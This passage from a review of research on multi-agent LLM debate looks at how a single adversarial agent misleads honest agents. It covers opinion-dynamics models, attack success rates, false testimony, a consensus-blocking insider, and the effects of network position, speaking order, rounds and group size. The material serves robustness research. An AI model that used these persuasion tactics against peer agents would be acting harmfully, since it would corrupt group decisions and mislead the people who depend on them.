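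Either version could describe a language model. An agent's first answer is one text among several in its input, so its influence might shrink as more peers add their messages. But a model that can work out the answer again in every round may stay equally anchored to its first answer however many messages it receives.

The calculation also assumes that the adversary gets the same weight as any other peer. If it always gets a share *w* of the weight given to peers, the final belief is *uw*/(γ + *uw*), which again does not depend on group size. With γ = 0.2, α = 0 and *w* = 0.5, the belief ends at 0.67 in any group, as it does in a group of three with equal weights. The Abedini study therefore treats reducing the adversary's weight as a separate defence.

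In one debate that Abedini and colleagues printed, a real agent departs far from equal weights. The agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, must choose a tool for sending a text message and checking the balance of a messaging account. The correct choice is "SMS_v2", but the adversary argues for "petFood", claiming that the obvious name is a decoy and that "petFood" is the real tool's internal label. One honest agent in the middle reads everyone's messages, and the others read only what the middle agent writes. All five honest agents start with the correct tool. After one exchange, the middle agent's belief in "petFood" is 0.8, although the adversary is only one of its five peers. Equal weights would have given about 0.2 or 0.3. By the next round, all the others have followed.

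### How well the model fits

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round debates with six language models, using 100 questions from a set about common sense and 100 from a set about which software tool suits a request. Every agent reported its beliefs in each round without using the equation, and the researchers then looked for the values of γ, α and the weights that best reproduced these reports.

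The fitted model accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in beliefs. The fit was best for Gemini 3 Flash and worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six language models. When the researchers fitted the model to only the earlier rounds, it still accounted for 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because beliefs usually settled before the tenth round, after which predicting no change is nearly always right. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) used a harder test, which scored the Friedkin-Johnsen model on how much beliefs change from one round to the next. The model explained only 4–12% of the variation in these changes on debates it had not been fitted to. The paper's debates had no adversary, and two of the three language models barely changed their beliefs, so the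 Friedkin-Johnsen model also had less change to explain.

The prediction about size depends mostly on the value of γ. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated γ for groups of five identical agents that discussed for 20 rounds what kind of person "Noah" is, a question with no right answer. The average γ ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. With the fitted values of γ and α, a fixed adversary in a group of ten would bring the honest agents' belief to 0.27 if they ran on GPT-4o mini and to 0.79 if they ran on Mistral Large. The Mistral figure is less reliable because the mathematical model fitted those agents worst. Agents may also be more stubborn about a fact they can check than about a stranger's character.

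Anchoring can protect a group from its own communication errors as well as from an adversary. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models slightly distort beliefs when they pass them on as text. In groups without anchoring, these distortions added up to a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored groups of the same models stayed close to the beliefs they should have held.

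### Anchors other than the first answer

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, every new belief is an average of earlier ones, so no belief can leave the range of the initial beliefs. If three agents start between 50% and 60% sure of an answer, none of them can become 70% sure.

Real agents sometimes become more confident in an answer than any of them was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent read one neighbour's answers and revised its own over five rounds. In 77% of the debates among copies of Llama-3.1-70B, some agent's belief in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial belief. In one COVID case, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The same happened in 23% of debates with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

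Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a "hidden anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling the agent towards it and can differ from the agent's first answer. For Llama, adding such an anchor raised the share of changes explained in new debates from about 5% to 44%. For gpt-oss-20b, it made the predictions much worse. The researchers inferred the anchors from the debates rather than observing them inside the models, so other explanations remain possible. For example, an agent may reasonably become more confident when a peer independently reaches the same diagnosis. The pull is not always towards the correct disease. Llama's groups ended on it in only 43% of debates, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

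Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also found that an agent's initial opinion does little to anchor it. They gave each of 30 agents a stance on climate change, vaccines or gun control and let the agents exchange posts. The initial stance never had a weight above 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agents of it. A pull towards one opinion shared by all copies of the model had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, more than the neighbours' opinions had in any of the nine combinations of model and topic. Some of this pull may come from how the researchers measured opinions.

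In a debate about facts, an honest agent's first answer is usually the one its model gives most often, so an anchor to either answer pulls the same way and the formula still works. If an agent gets its first answer wrong by chance, an anchor to that answer would hold it to the mistake, while an anchor to the model's usual answer could help it recover. But if the model's usual answer is wrong, an anchor to it pulls the whole group away from the truth even without an adversary.

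### One adversary in three kinds of network

The model also predicts that an adversary's influence depends on who reads its messages. Abedini and colleagues tested this with groups of six agents. In one arrangement, every agent read every other agent's messages. In the other, all messages passed through one agent at a hub, and the adversary was either at the hub or at the edge. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0, the honest agents' average final belief in the model is 0.80 when the adversary is at the hub, 0.44 when everyone reads everyone, and 0.28 when the adversary is at the edge.

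The experiment measured an attack success rate, which is the share of honest agents that started with the correct answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right without an adversary. The rate averaged 65% with the adversary at the hub, 33% in the fully connected group and 24% with the adversary at the edge. A success rate is not an average belief, but the order matches the model's prediction.

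The prediction about agreeableness did less well. Abedini and colleagues use this word for 1 − α, the readiness to accept peers' views, and varied it through the honest agents' prompts. According to the formula, more agreeable agents should always end up closer to the adversary. The table gives the success rate on the common-sense questions for honest agents with medium and high agreeableness. (The caption of the original table calls the trait stubbornness, but the prompts and the results at the hub fit agreeableness.)

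| Model | Adversary at hub, medium | Adversary at hub, high | Fully connected, medium | Fully connected, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 99% | 25% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 87% | 6% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 30% | 61% | 10% | 46% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89% | 90% | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 78% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 99% | 10% | 2% |

When the honest agents could hear only the adversary, the more agreeable ones did worse with every model, though for Ministral the difference was negligible. In the fully connected group, the more agreeable agents did worse, as predicted, with three models but not with the other three. The two settings differed most for GPT-OSS-120B, whose agreeable agents almost always gave in to an adversary at the hub but almost never did when they could also read four honest peers. This is probably because agreeable agents go along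 with the majority of their peers, and in the fully connected group the majority was right.

### When agents follow the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this kind of behaviour. Their agents chose between two meaningless labels. One agent at a time read a list of the others' current choices, without reasons, and picked a label. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability of picking a given label followed

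*P* = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

Here *m* is the balance of opinion among the other agents, from −1 when they all prefer the other label to +1 when they all prefer this one. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The number β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it joins the majority more reliably.

Averaging gives a lone dissenter influence proportional to its share of the peers, but the majority-force rule gives it much less. The table below compares the two rules at β = 3.75, a value that reproduces how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement. The last column shows the belief after one exchange with γ = 0 and α = 0.

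| Agents in the group | Correct peers : adversary | Chance of picking the adversary's answer (majority force) | Belief in the adversary's answer (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 : 1 | 2.3% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8 : 1 | 0.3% | 0.11 |

In a large group, an honest agent that switches to the adversary's answer will probably switch back at its next turn, since most of its peers still disagree with it. Under averaging, by contrast, even small shifts remain in the group and add up. But once most agents are wrong, the majority force helps the adversary. With six wrong peers out of nine, an honest agent picks the wrong answer 92% of the time.

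Less capable models had a weaker majority force, and for most models the force declined as the group grew. At β = 1, a lone dissenter among nine peers would win over an agent 17% of the time, though largely because such an agent chooses almost at random. De Marzo and colleagues tested only groups of ten or more, so the figures for three and five agents are extrapolated from the rule. Neither label was correct, so the agents had no view of their own to defend.

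The rule fits the results with scripted peers, where large models hardly ever adopt a minority's bare answer. It also fits the agreeable agents running on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, but it can't explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash. With four correct peers and one adversary, a majority force of 3.75 would make an agent pick the wrong answer about 1% of the time, yet 92% of Gemini's agreeable agents ended up wrong. These agents had read the adversary's arguments as well as its answer, and their instructions were to let the most persuasive arguments guide them. More honest peers should therefore help a lot if agents mainly count answers, and much less if one good argument can outweigh the rest.

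## Whether more rounds help the group recover

A longer debate helps only if the agents correct more errors than they introduce while debating. Even when every agent is honest, this seems to hold only for the first few rounds, if at all.

### Extra rounds among honest agents

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several debate methods on 13 question sets and varied the number of rounds for two small models. Accuracy fluctuated or stayed level as the debates got longer. On text-based mathematics problems, it declined slightly after the first rounds. Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65% of them, the agents had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17%, the correct answer had come up but the final step didn't select it. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often debate corrects a mistake.

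Debate sometimes does harm from the start. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups were always less accurate after debate than before it on CommonSenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback between one and five times. Their joint accuracy peaked at 79.7% after one exchange, partly because one of the models tended to get stuck in loops in longer discussions.

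Other results are more favourable. In *The Value of Variance* (2026), groups of five agents running on different models gained about two to three percentage points for every five additional rounds, in debates of up to ten rounds. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes studies in which performance on easy tasks peaked after one or two rounds, while complex tasks benefited from more. It also notes that many studies stop at three or four rounds.

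The review suggests that the gains are small because agents usually settle on an answer within two or three rounds and then have little left to discuss. An adversary keeps the disagreement going because it never agrees with a correct majority. Extra rounds could therefore help or hurt the group more when an adversary is present.

### Nine rounds with an adversary

Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether honest agents would eventually use their own knowledge to counteract an adversary. Three agents, one of them the adversary, debated questions from TruthfulQA for up to nine rounds. Agents that had switched to the wrong answer stayed with it, and the researchers concluded that more rounds are not a suitable defence. They also judged three rounds to be the best compromise between robustness and cost, using a method that looks for the bend in a curve. This suggests that most of the change had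 happened by then.

Recovery is hard in a group of three because no one argues for the correct answer once both honest agents have switched. After the third round of the buffer-overflow debate, six more rounds would only have given each agent more arguments for B. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also predicts that honest agents who start out right won't recover, since the adversary never stops influencing them.

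In a larger group, an agent misled by an adversary can sometimes recover, at least while the majority is still right. Zhang and colleagues describe one debate in which a misled honest agent returned to the correct answer after reviewing what most of the others had said.

Extra rounds can also make no difference. Liu and colleagues repeated some of their attacks with one, two and three rounds of debate. The success rate was roughly the same each time because the honest agents in those debates rarely changed sides.

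### How much of the loss comes first

If later rounds mostly preserve an early loss, accuracy should fall sharply after the agents first read one another's answers, then change little. Zhang and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy after each of the first two exchanges. The table shows it in percentage points for two honest agents and one adversary.

| Model | After the first exchange | After the second |
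|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −30 | −15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −16 | −16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −14 |
| QwQ 32B | −3 | −2 |

Zhang and colleagues compare the pattern to a rumour that spreads quickly at first and then slows down, but their figures fit this only loosely. Of the 20 combinations of model and group size with one adversary, the first exchange did more damage in 11 and the second in seven, with two ties. With three honest agents, the second exchange did more damage for three of the four models. So the adversary often still had agents left to persuade in the third round.

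Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, found a much clearer early loss in a different kind of task. Five agents must work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent has seen only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to reconstruct the whole sequence. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Only two agents, Hannah and Lucas, saw the last move.

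Each agent first gives a private answer based on what it saw. It then reads the others' testimonies and any messages it has received, and answers again. Three rounds of open discussion follow, with another private answer after each. Yan and colleagues ran 120 such stories twice with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5), once with all five agents honest and once with one of the two witnesses to the last move lying. In one third of the stories, the lie was an invented extra move, such as the turnip going back into the green bottle.

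The next table shows how often at least three of the other four agents chose the true location. The figures for after the testimonies are calculated from the changes that Yan and colleagues report.

| | After reading the testimonies | After three rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| One adversary | 12.2% | 14.2% |

The groups with an adversary finished 58.3 points behind the honest groups, and about 85% of that gap existed before the discussion began. Discussion raised the honest groups' scores by almost 11 points and those of the groups with an adversary by only two.

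The discussion did more harm than these figures suggest, because they count only correct majorities. With an adversary present, the share of groups with a majority for the adversary's false location rose by 15.8 points over the three rounds. Most of the groups that shifted had been undecided. By the end, about half of the groups that missed the truth had a majority for the false location, and the other half had no majority. The first exchange kept most groups from finding the truth, and in the later rounds many undecided groups settled on the false location.

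### When the adversary leaves early

An early loss could persist because the adversary keeps arguing or because the honest agents sustain the loss themselves. To separate these explanations, Yan and colleagues removed the adversarial witness after its testimony, so it could not join the discussion or vote. They ran this test only with GPT-5.5.

When the witness left without contributing anything, the other four agents found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they did so in only 37, about as few as when the adversary stayed for the whole debate. The four honest agents had enough evidence to find the answer without the witness, so the drop came from the false testimony rather than from missing information. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the 120 stories still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion.

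The adversary's continued presence made honest agents mention its testimony more often but had little effect on the final answers, because honest agents were already passing the claim on. The false account also spread more easily than the true one. In the full debates with an adversary, 83% of the agents that had relied only on the honest witness's account in the first discussion round had also taken up the false account by the second. Only 38% of those that had relied on the false account took up the true one.

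Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves and commented after each round. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell. The observers made the groups more cautious but did not help them tell which witness was lying.

This task favours the adversary in a way ordinary exam questions don't, because an agent that did not see the last move can't check what happened and has to decide whom to believe. Yan and colleagues also set the models' reasoning to low or switched it off. An agent that can derive the answer again in each round should have a better chance of recovering.

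### Facts that disappear from the discussion

Honest agents may also fail to recover because the facts that would refute the adversary drop out of the conversation. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of facts. They broke news stories and moral dilemmas into short factual statements and labelled a fact critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position on a disputed question. After each of three exchanges, GPT-5 checked which facts the agents' messages still contained.

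Facts disappeared quickly even without an adversary. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and every agent read all the others' messages, 65.9% of the critical facts appeared in at least one agent's message after the first exchange, 43.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third. Agents that rewrote their own statements three times without reading anyone else's lost only 19.2% of the facts. Most of the loss therefore came from the discussion, probably because agents summarised one another's points and moved towards agreement.

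Wan and colleagues then added an adversary to the news discussions. GPT-5 wrote a plausible false claim based on each article, and the adversary was given this claim as evidence and a position opposed to the honest agents'. The honest agents held only true facts. GPT-4.1 recognised every false claim when given the full article, so the articles contained evidence against them.

After the discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false claim. When the claim had appeared early on, only 12.6% of cases ended with a conclusion free of it. This definition of recovery is strict. GPT-5 was instructed to count even a partial statement or an implication as containing the claim, so a group that had mostly abandoned it could still count as a failure. In some settings, the claim spread less when the honest agents exchanged more messages with each other, which suggests that extra discussion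 helps more when the adversary isn't taking part.

Wan and colleagues also report that honest agents retained 19.3% of critical facts with the adversary present, compared with 46.5% without it. This comparison seems to overstate the adversary's effect. In the paper's main results, 46.5% is the figure for moral dilemmas, but the adversary took part only in discussions of news, where agents retained 32.2% without it. Against that baseline, the adversary would account for a drop of about 13 points instead of 27. Honest discussion alone removed about two thirds of the critical facts, considerably more than the adversary did.

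### Speaking in turn

The first exchange may matter even more if the agents speak one after another. Zhang and colleagues compared the standard protocol, in which all the agents answer at once, with two versions in which they speak in turn, either from the beginning or after a first round of independent answers.

Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents resisted one adversary best when all agents spoke at once and worst when they spoke in turn from the beginning. A third arrangement fell in between. Other models mostly showed the same order. Speaking in turn lets a wrong answer spread further in a single round, because an agent that has just adopted it can pass it to the next speaker. An agent that speaks after the adversary also reads an argument for the wrong answer before committing to an answer of its own.

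The real difference may be larger than Zhang and colleagues' System Defense Index shows. The index excludes honest agents that give the adversary's answer in the first round. This is reasonable when the first answers are independent, but when agents speak in turn from the beginning, the adversary may already have persuaded some of the excluded agents.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the advantage of speaking first in debates without an adversary. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn for four rounds, with the stronger model either first or last. When the two models gave different answers alone and the debate ended on one of those answers, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%.

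One transcript from Xu and colleagues shows how an early answer can settle a debate. The question is how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, a small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the stronger model gave the correct answer, the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two weaker agents had answered with the thickness of the key, and it immediately agreed with them. All three kept that wrong answer through the fourth round. When the researchers instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, it defended the correct answer, and both weaker agents switched to it in the second round.

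An adversary that speaks first would probably gain a similar advantage, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. When a stronger model speaks last instead of first, it faces two peers who usually agree with each other, so part of its loss of influence could come from being outnumbered.

### An adversary that arrives late

If early messages matter so much, a group should be safer when the adversary joins after the honest agents have agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this in six-round debates, keeping the adversary out for up to three rounds, until the honest agents had reached a consensus. In every case, the groups scored higher on the System Defense Index than when the adversary took part from the beginning.

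Some of this improvement may come from the way the index works. It multiplies the share of all answers that differ from the adversary's by the round in which agents first adopt that answer, divided by the number of rounds plus one. Suppose an adversary always persuades every honest agent one round after it first speaks, and they never change back. If it speaks from the first round, the honest agents resist in only one round out of six and give in in the second. The index is then

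1/6 × 2/7 ≈ 0.05.

If the same adversary joins in the fourth round, they resist in four rounds out of six and give in in the fifth:

4/6 × 5/7 ≈ 0.48.

If the index covers all six rounds, as its definition implies, it rises tenfold even though the adversary is equally persuasive and the debate ends in the same wrong consensus. A late adversary also has fewer turns to persuade anyone, which would lower its actual success rate too. A fairer test would give the adversary the same number of rounds in both conditions and score only the rounds after it arrives.

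Agreement itself probably offers some protection. A late adversary faces a united majority in its first round, and Du and colleagues had already found shared answers hard to change. But the facts every copy agrees on are also ones the model has learned well, so the agreement may be partly a sign of that learning rather than the cause of the resistance.

### When another round makes a difference

The evidence best fits a pattern in which the group loses accuracy early and later rounds neither reverse the loss nor steadily increase it. This evidence is strongest for small groups, where persuading one or two agents leaves nobody defending the correct answer, and for claims that the honest agents can't check. In those debates, the honest agents sustain the error themselves, so silencing the adversary after its first message comes too late.

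Further rounds make things worse when many honest agents are still undecided or have only just begun to doubt the correct answer. The clearest example is the groups in Yan and colleagues' experiment that went from having no majority to having a majority for a wrong answer. Extending the debate until the agents agree would be particularly risky here, because the debate would continue while the adversary still has agents to persuade. Where honest agents rarely change their answers, extra rounds mostly add computation.

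A group is probably most likely to recover when most of its honest agents are still right and each can work out the answer again. None of these experiments shows groups that had agreed on the adversary's answer regularly recovering just by debating longer. Most of the experiments used short debates and kept the agents' reasoning brief, so current models with room to recheck their answers might do better.

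## Whether more debaters dilute the adversary

In a larger group, a lone adversary casts a smaller share of the votes and writes a smaller share of the messages that each honest agent reads. Extra honest agents could therefore protect the group by outvoting the adversary or by making one another harder to persuade.

Studies that varied group size seem to disagree about how well adding debaters dilutes the adversary's influence. Amayuelas and colleagues found that larger groups were more accurate but still lost accuracy from round to round. Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger groups resist attacks better. Ju and colleagues report that their insider still disrupted groups with eight honest agents after 50 rounds. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

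### One adversary and a growing number of honest agents

Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates on TruthfulQA with two to six agents, including one adversary. With two agents, accuracy was close to zero, because a single correct vote can at best tie with the adversary's. Larger groups were more accurate, but accuracy fell over the rounds "in a similar proportion" at each size, and the researchers concluded that the adversary persuades the others however many there are.

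The higher accuracy of larger groups is weak evidence about persuasion, because the adversary's own vote counts for less as the group grows. The proportional fall in accuracy is more informative. Suppose each honest agent is right 70% of the time before the discussion and 60% afterwards, in a group of any size. If the adversary's vote counts and the agents err independently, the majority vote's accuracy falls from 49% to 36% in a group of three and from 65% to 48% in a group of five. Both groups lose about 27% of their initial accuracy. So if the adversary persuaded each honest agent equally often at every group size, we would expect accuracy to fall by a similar proportion.

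Zhang and colleagues got a different result. They combined one to five honest agents with one or two adversaries and ran three-round debates with four models. Their main question set had 100 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and CommonsenseQA. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the first round to the last with one adversary.

| Model | 1 honest agent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
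| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 45 | 34 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 32 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| QwQ 32B | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

For three of the four models, the fall with five honest agents was less than half the fall with two. QwQ lost little when it had at least one honest peer.

These scores apparently leave out the adversaries' votes. When one honest agent faced two adversaries, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 78 points. If the adversaries had voted, the correct answer would have been outnumbered from the start, and accuracy could not have fallen so far. The falls in the table therefore reflect persuasion. The reported accuracy could be either the honest agents' average or the result of a vote among them. If it is a vote, larger groups may look better partly because the other honest agents outvoted one that had been persuaded.

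### What the System Defense Index adds

The System Defense Index, which Zhang and colleagues use as their main measure, helps with this problem because it is built from individual answers. For one question, it is

SDI = *F*/(*T* + 1) × (1 − *A*).

*T* is the number of rounds. *A* is the share of the honest agents' answers, across all rounds, that match the adversary's. *F* is the average round in which an honest agent first gives the adversary's answer, counted as *T* + 1 for an agent that never does.

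In a three-round debate, an agent that never gives in has *F* = 4 and *A* = 0, so its index is 1. An agent that gives in in the second round and stays there has *F* = 2 and *A* = 2/3, which makes

2/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17.

If a group contains one agent of each kind, *F* is 3 and *A* is 1/3, and the index is

3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

The average of the two agents' separate scores would be 0.58, so a group with mixed reactions scores a little lower than its members would on average if scored separately. Adding honest agents therefore does not automatically raise the index, and may lower it slightly. The index still tended to rise with group size for all four models, though not at every step. This is fairly good evidence that each honest agent was harder to persuade when it had more honest peers.

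Zhang and colleagues compare this to people who become more committed to a view when they find that most of their group shares it. As evidence, they counted how many different answers each agent gave during a debate, and found that agents in larger groups usually gave fewer. But an agent that nobody persuades also gives fewer answers, so the count is mostly another measure of the result rather than an explanation for it. The agents may simply have followed the majority, as many models do when they read their peers' bare answers. The averaging model of stubborn agents also predicts that an adversary has less influence on each honest agent in a larger group, at least in a short debate.

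It is less clear why Amayuelas and colleagues saw no such protection. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so its wrong answers may have been plausible enough that additional honest agents gave the correct side little support. They also used only 100 questions, so a moderate change in the adversary's persuasiveness would have been hard to detect in the majority's accuracy.

### Why eight honest agents could not agree

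Ju and colleagues tested larger groups only in the number-line game, in which agents start at random positions and have to gather at the same one. Four to eight honest agents played with either the insider or one more honest agent, so the compared groups were the same size. The study ran 800 games for each size and condition. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed.

| Honest agents scored | 10 rounds, no insider | 10 rounds, insider | 50 rounds, no insider | 50 rounds, insider |
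|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39.0% | 15.5% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 11.9% | 53.5% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 31.9% | 11.5% | 52.0% | 36.9% |
| 7 | 32.5% | 11.0% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 32.9% | 13.1% | 55.4% | 38.4% |

After 50 rounds, the insider had reduced agreement by 29 points in the smallest groups and by 15 to 19 points in the others. Beyond five honest agents, the effect showed no steady trend. Results varied a lot between batches of games, so even the larger drop in the smallest groups could be partly due to chance. The mix of agents also changed with group size, because each group had one agent instructed to be stubborn and the agents added to it were neutral or suggestible.

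Extra rounds helped few of the attacked groups agree. The share that had agreed rose by only 8 to 12 percentage points between the 30th and the 50th round, and more than 60% of the groups never agreed.

This is compatible with the finding that larger groups resist better in factual debates. The game requires unanimity, so the insider succeeds if it keeps one honest agent from agreeing with the rest, and each added honest agent gives it another target. In a majority vote among eight honest agents, persuading one usually doesn't change the outcome. The game also has no correct position, so the honest agents had no evidence to defend. The result is a reason for caution about consensus rules, but it is weak evidence about voting on questions of fact. Ju and colleagues always used three honest agents in their factual debates, so it is unknown whether the trained insider's 43.5-point effect would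 hold in a larger group.

Which agents could read the insider's messages mattered more in this game than how many agents took part. With five honest agents who all read one another's messages, the insider cut agreement within 20 rounds from 38.4% to 17.7%. When the insider could reach only a stubborn agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, agreement rose from 80.4% to 88.1%.

### Outvoting without discussion

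When honest agents outnumber an adversary, the group may get the right answer because of their numbers rather than the discussion. Becker and colleagues can separate the two effects because they matched each debate with a silent vote in which a false passage misled the same number of agents.

They repeated the comparison with none, one, two and all three agents misled. Besides the moral judgments in ETHICS, they used WinoGrande, where a model must choose which of two words fits a sentence, and Complex Web Questions, where it must combine several facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three models. It lists the matched vote first, then the debate, which was also decided by a vote.

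| Misled agents | ETHICS | WinoGrande | Complex Web Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 88.3% / 88.9% | 83.8% / 85.2% | 50.3% / 51.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 85.9% / 77.2% | 80.0% / 74.5% | 46.0% / 45.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 37.4% / 56.1% | 53.4% / 59.7% | 25.5% / 36.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.5% / 43.5% | 45.8% / 48.5% | 19.7% / 31.4% |

One misled agent lowered the silent vote's accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. The drop is far smaller than it would be with independent agents, because copies of a model tend to agree and the misled copy was sometimes right anyway. In the debates, one misled agent lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, so discussion added no protection.

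With two misled agents, the silent vote collapsed while the debates declined more gradually. Discussion lets the minority influence the result, which does harm when the majority is right and helps when the majority has been misled. When the majority was misled, debate scored up to 24 points higher than the matched vote, although Llama 3.3 70B still did worse in debate on WinoGrande.

So when a debating group withstands one misled agent, it is mainly because the other two outvote it. Results under a different decision rule support this. Becker and colleagues also scored the debates under a rule they call consensus, which takes the last speaker's final answer as the group's. With one misled agent, debates on moral questions scored 15 to 20 points below the matched vote under this rule, compared with 7 to 12 points below it when the agents voted. Under consensus, the misled agent sometimes decided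 the group's answer, and the other two could not overrule it.

The correct majority also rarely convinced the agents it outvoted. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10–36% of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the correct one.

### Dissent by honest agents and by adversaries

The misled agents gained influence by disagreeing often, not by being unusually persuasive. In groups with one misled agent, the others switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, depending on the model and task. They switched to a given uninformed agent's answer 0.03 to 0.15 times.

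Speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with the misled agent adopted its answer by the next turn in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. An extra honest agent may therefore help less if the adversary regularly speaks last.

All the misled agents in this experiment were honest, so a real adversary would probably do more damage. The misled agents gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn of only 30–64% of debates, and they were free to change their answers later. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries followed their misleading instructions about 96% of the time on the main question set. If frequent dissent sways a group, an adversary has an advantage over an honest agent that has read something false.

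For the same reason, a group with a majority of adversaries is unlikely to recover through debate. Even when all three agents had read the false passage, debate usually did better than the matched vote. No agent in those groups had better information than the others, so some must have reconsidered what they had read. An adversary would instead keep defending its target answer.

### More agents at the same share of adversaries

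Adding honest agents to a group with one adversary makes the group larger and the adversary's share of it smaller. If an operator adds agents from outside, the share of adversaries may not fall, because some of the new agents may be adversaries too. The relevant comparison in that case is between small and large groups with the same share of adversaries.

Even without any persuasion, the two cases are very different. Suppose honest agents are right with probability *p*, and a share *s* of the group always votes for the same wrong answer. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is close to *p*(1 − *s*). More agents make an outright majority for the correct answer more likely only if

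*p*(1 − *s*) > 1/2.

When a third of the group are adversaries, honest agents have to be right more than 75% of the time for correct votes to outnumber wrong ones on average. If honest agents are right 70% of the time and err independently, a group of three with one adversary reaches a correct majority in 49% of cases. A group of 15 with one adversary does so in 91% of cases. With five adversaries, a group of 15 does so in only 38% of cases.

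Amayuelas and colleagues, and Ju and colleagues in their scaling test, added only honest agents against a single adversary. Zhang and colleagues also tested two adversaries, so a group can be compared with one twice its size that has the same proportion of adversaries. Both adversaries argued for the same wrong answer, the option listed directly after the correct one. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first round to the last.

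| Model | 2 honest, 1 adversary | 4 honest, 1 adversary | 4 honest, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45 | 25 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32 | 5 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 7 | 20 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 2 | 14 |

Doubling only the number of honest agents reduced the average fall from 28 points to 10, but when the number of adversaries doubled too, the average fall was still about 25 points. The second adversary therefore removed most of the benefit of the extra honest agents. Doubling both sides also made little difference in groups split evenly between honest agents and adversaries, where the average fall was 46 points with one on each side and 49 with two. QwQ, however, did noticeably worse in the larger groups. With only 100 questions, small differences between these figures mean little.

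With the second adversary, honest agents also adopted the target answer earlier on average in every combination of model and group size. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average System Defense Index across the five group sizes fell from 0.81 to 0.68 on the main questions and from 0.67 to 0.53 on long stories that require several steps of reasoning.

Becker and colleagues varied the share of misled agents in groups of three and five on WinoGrande. The next table is ordered by that share and shows the average accuracy lost across the three models in debates with a vote, compared with a group of the same size with no misled agents.

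| Share misled | Group | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 5 | 5.6 |
| 33% | 1 of 3 | 10.7 |
| 40% | 2 of 5 | 16.0 |
| 60% | 3 of 5 | 22.0 |
| 67% | 2 of 3 | 25.5 |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | 28.8 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 33.7 |
| 100% | 3 of 3 | 36.7 |

The loss grows with the share of misled agents, and groups of three and five follow the same pattern. One misled agent did about half as much damage among five as among three, roughly the reduction expected from its smaller share alone. The groups of five had no matched vote, so how much of that improvement came from outvoting and how much from agents being harder to mislead can't be determined from the results.

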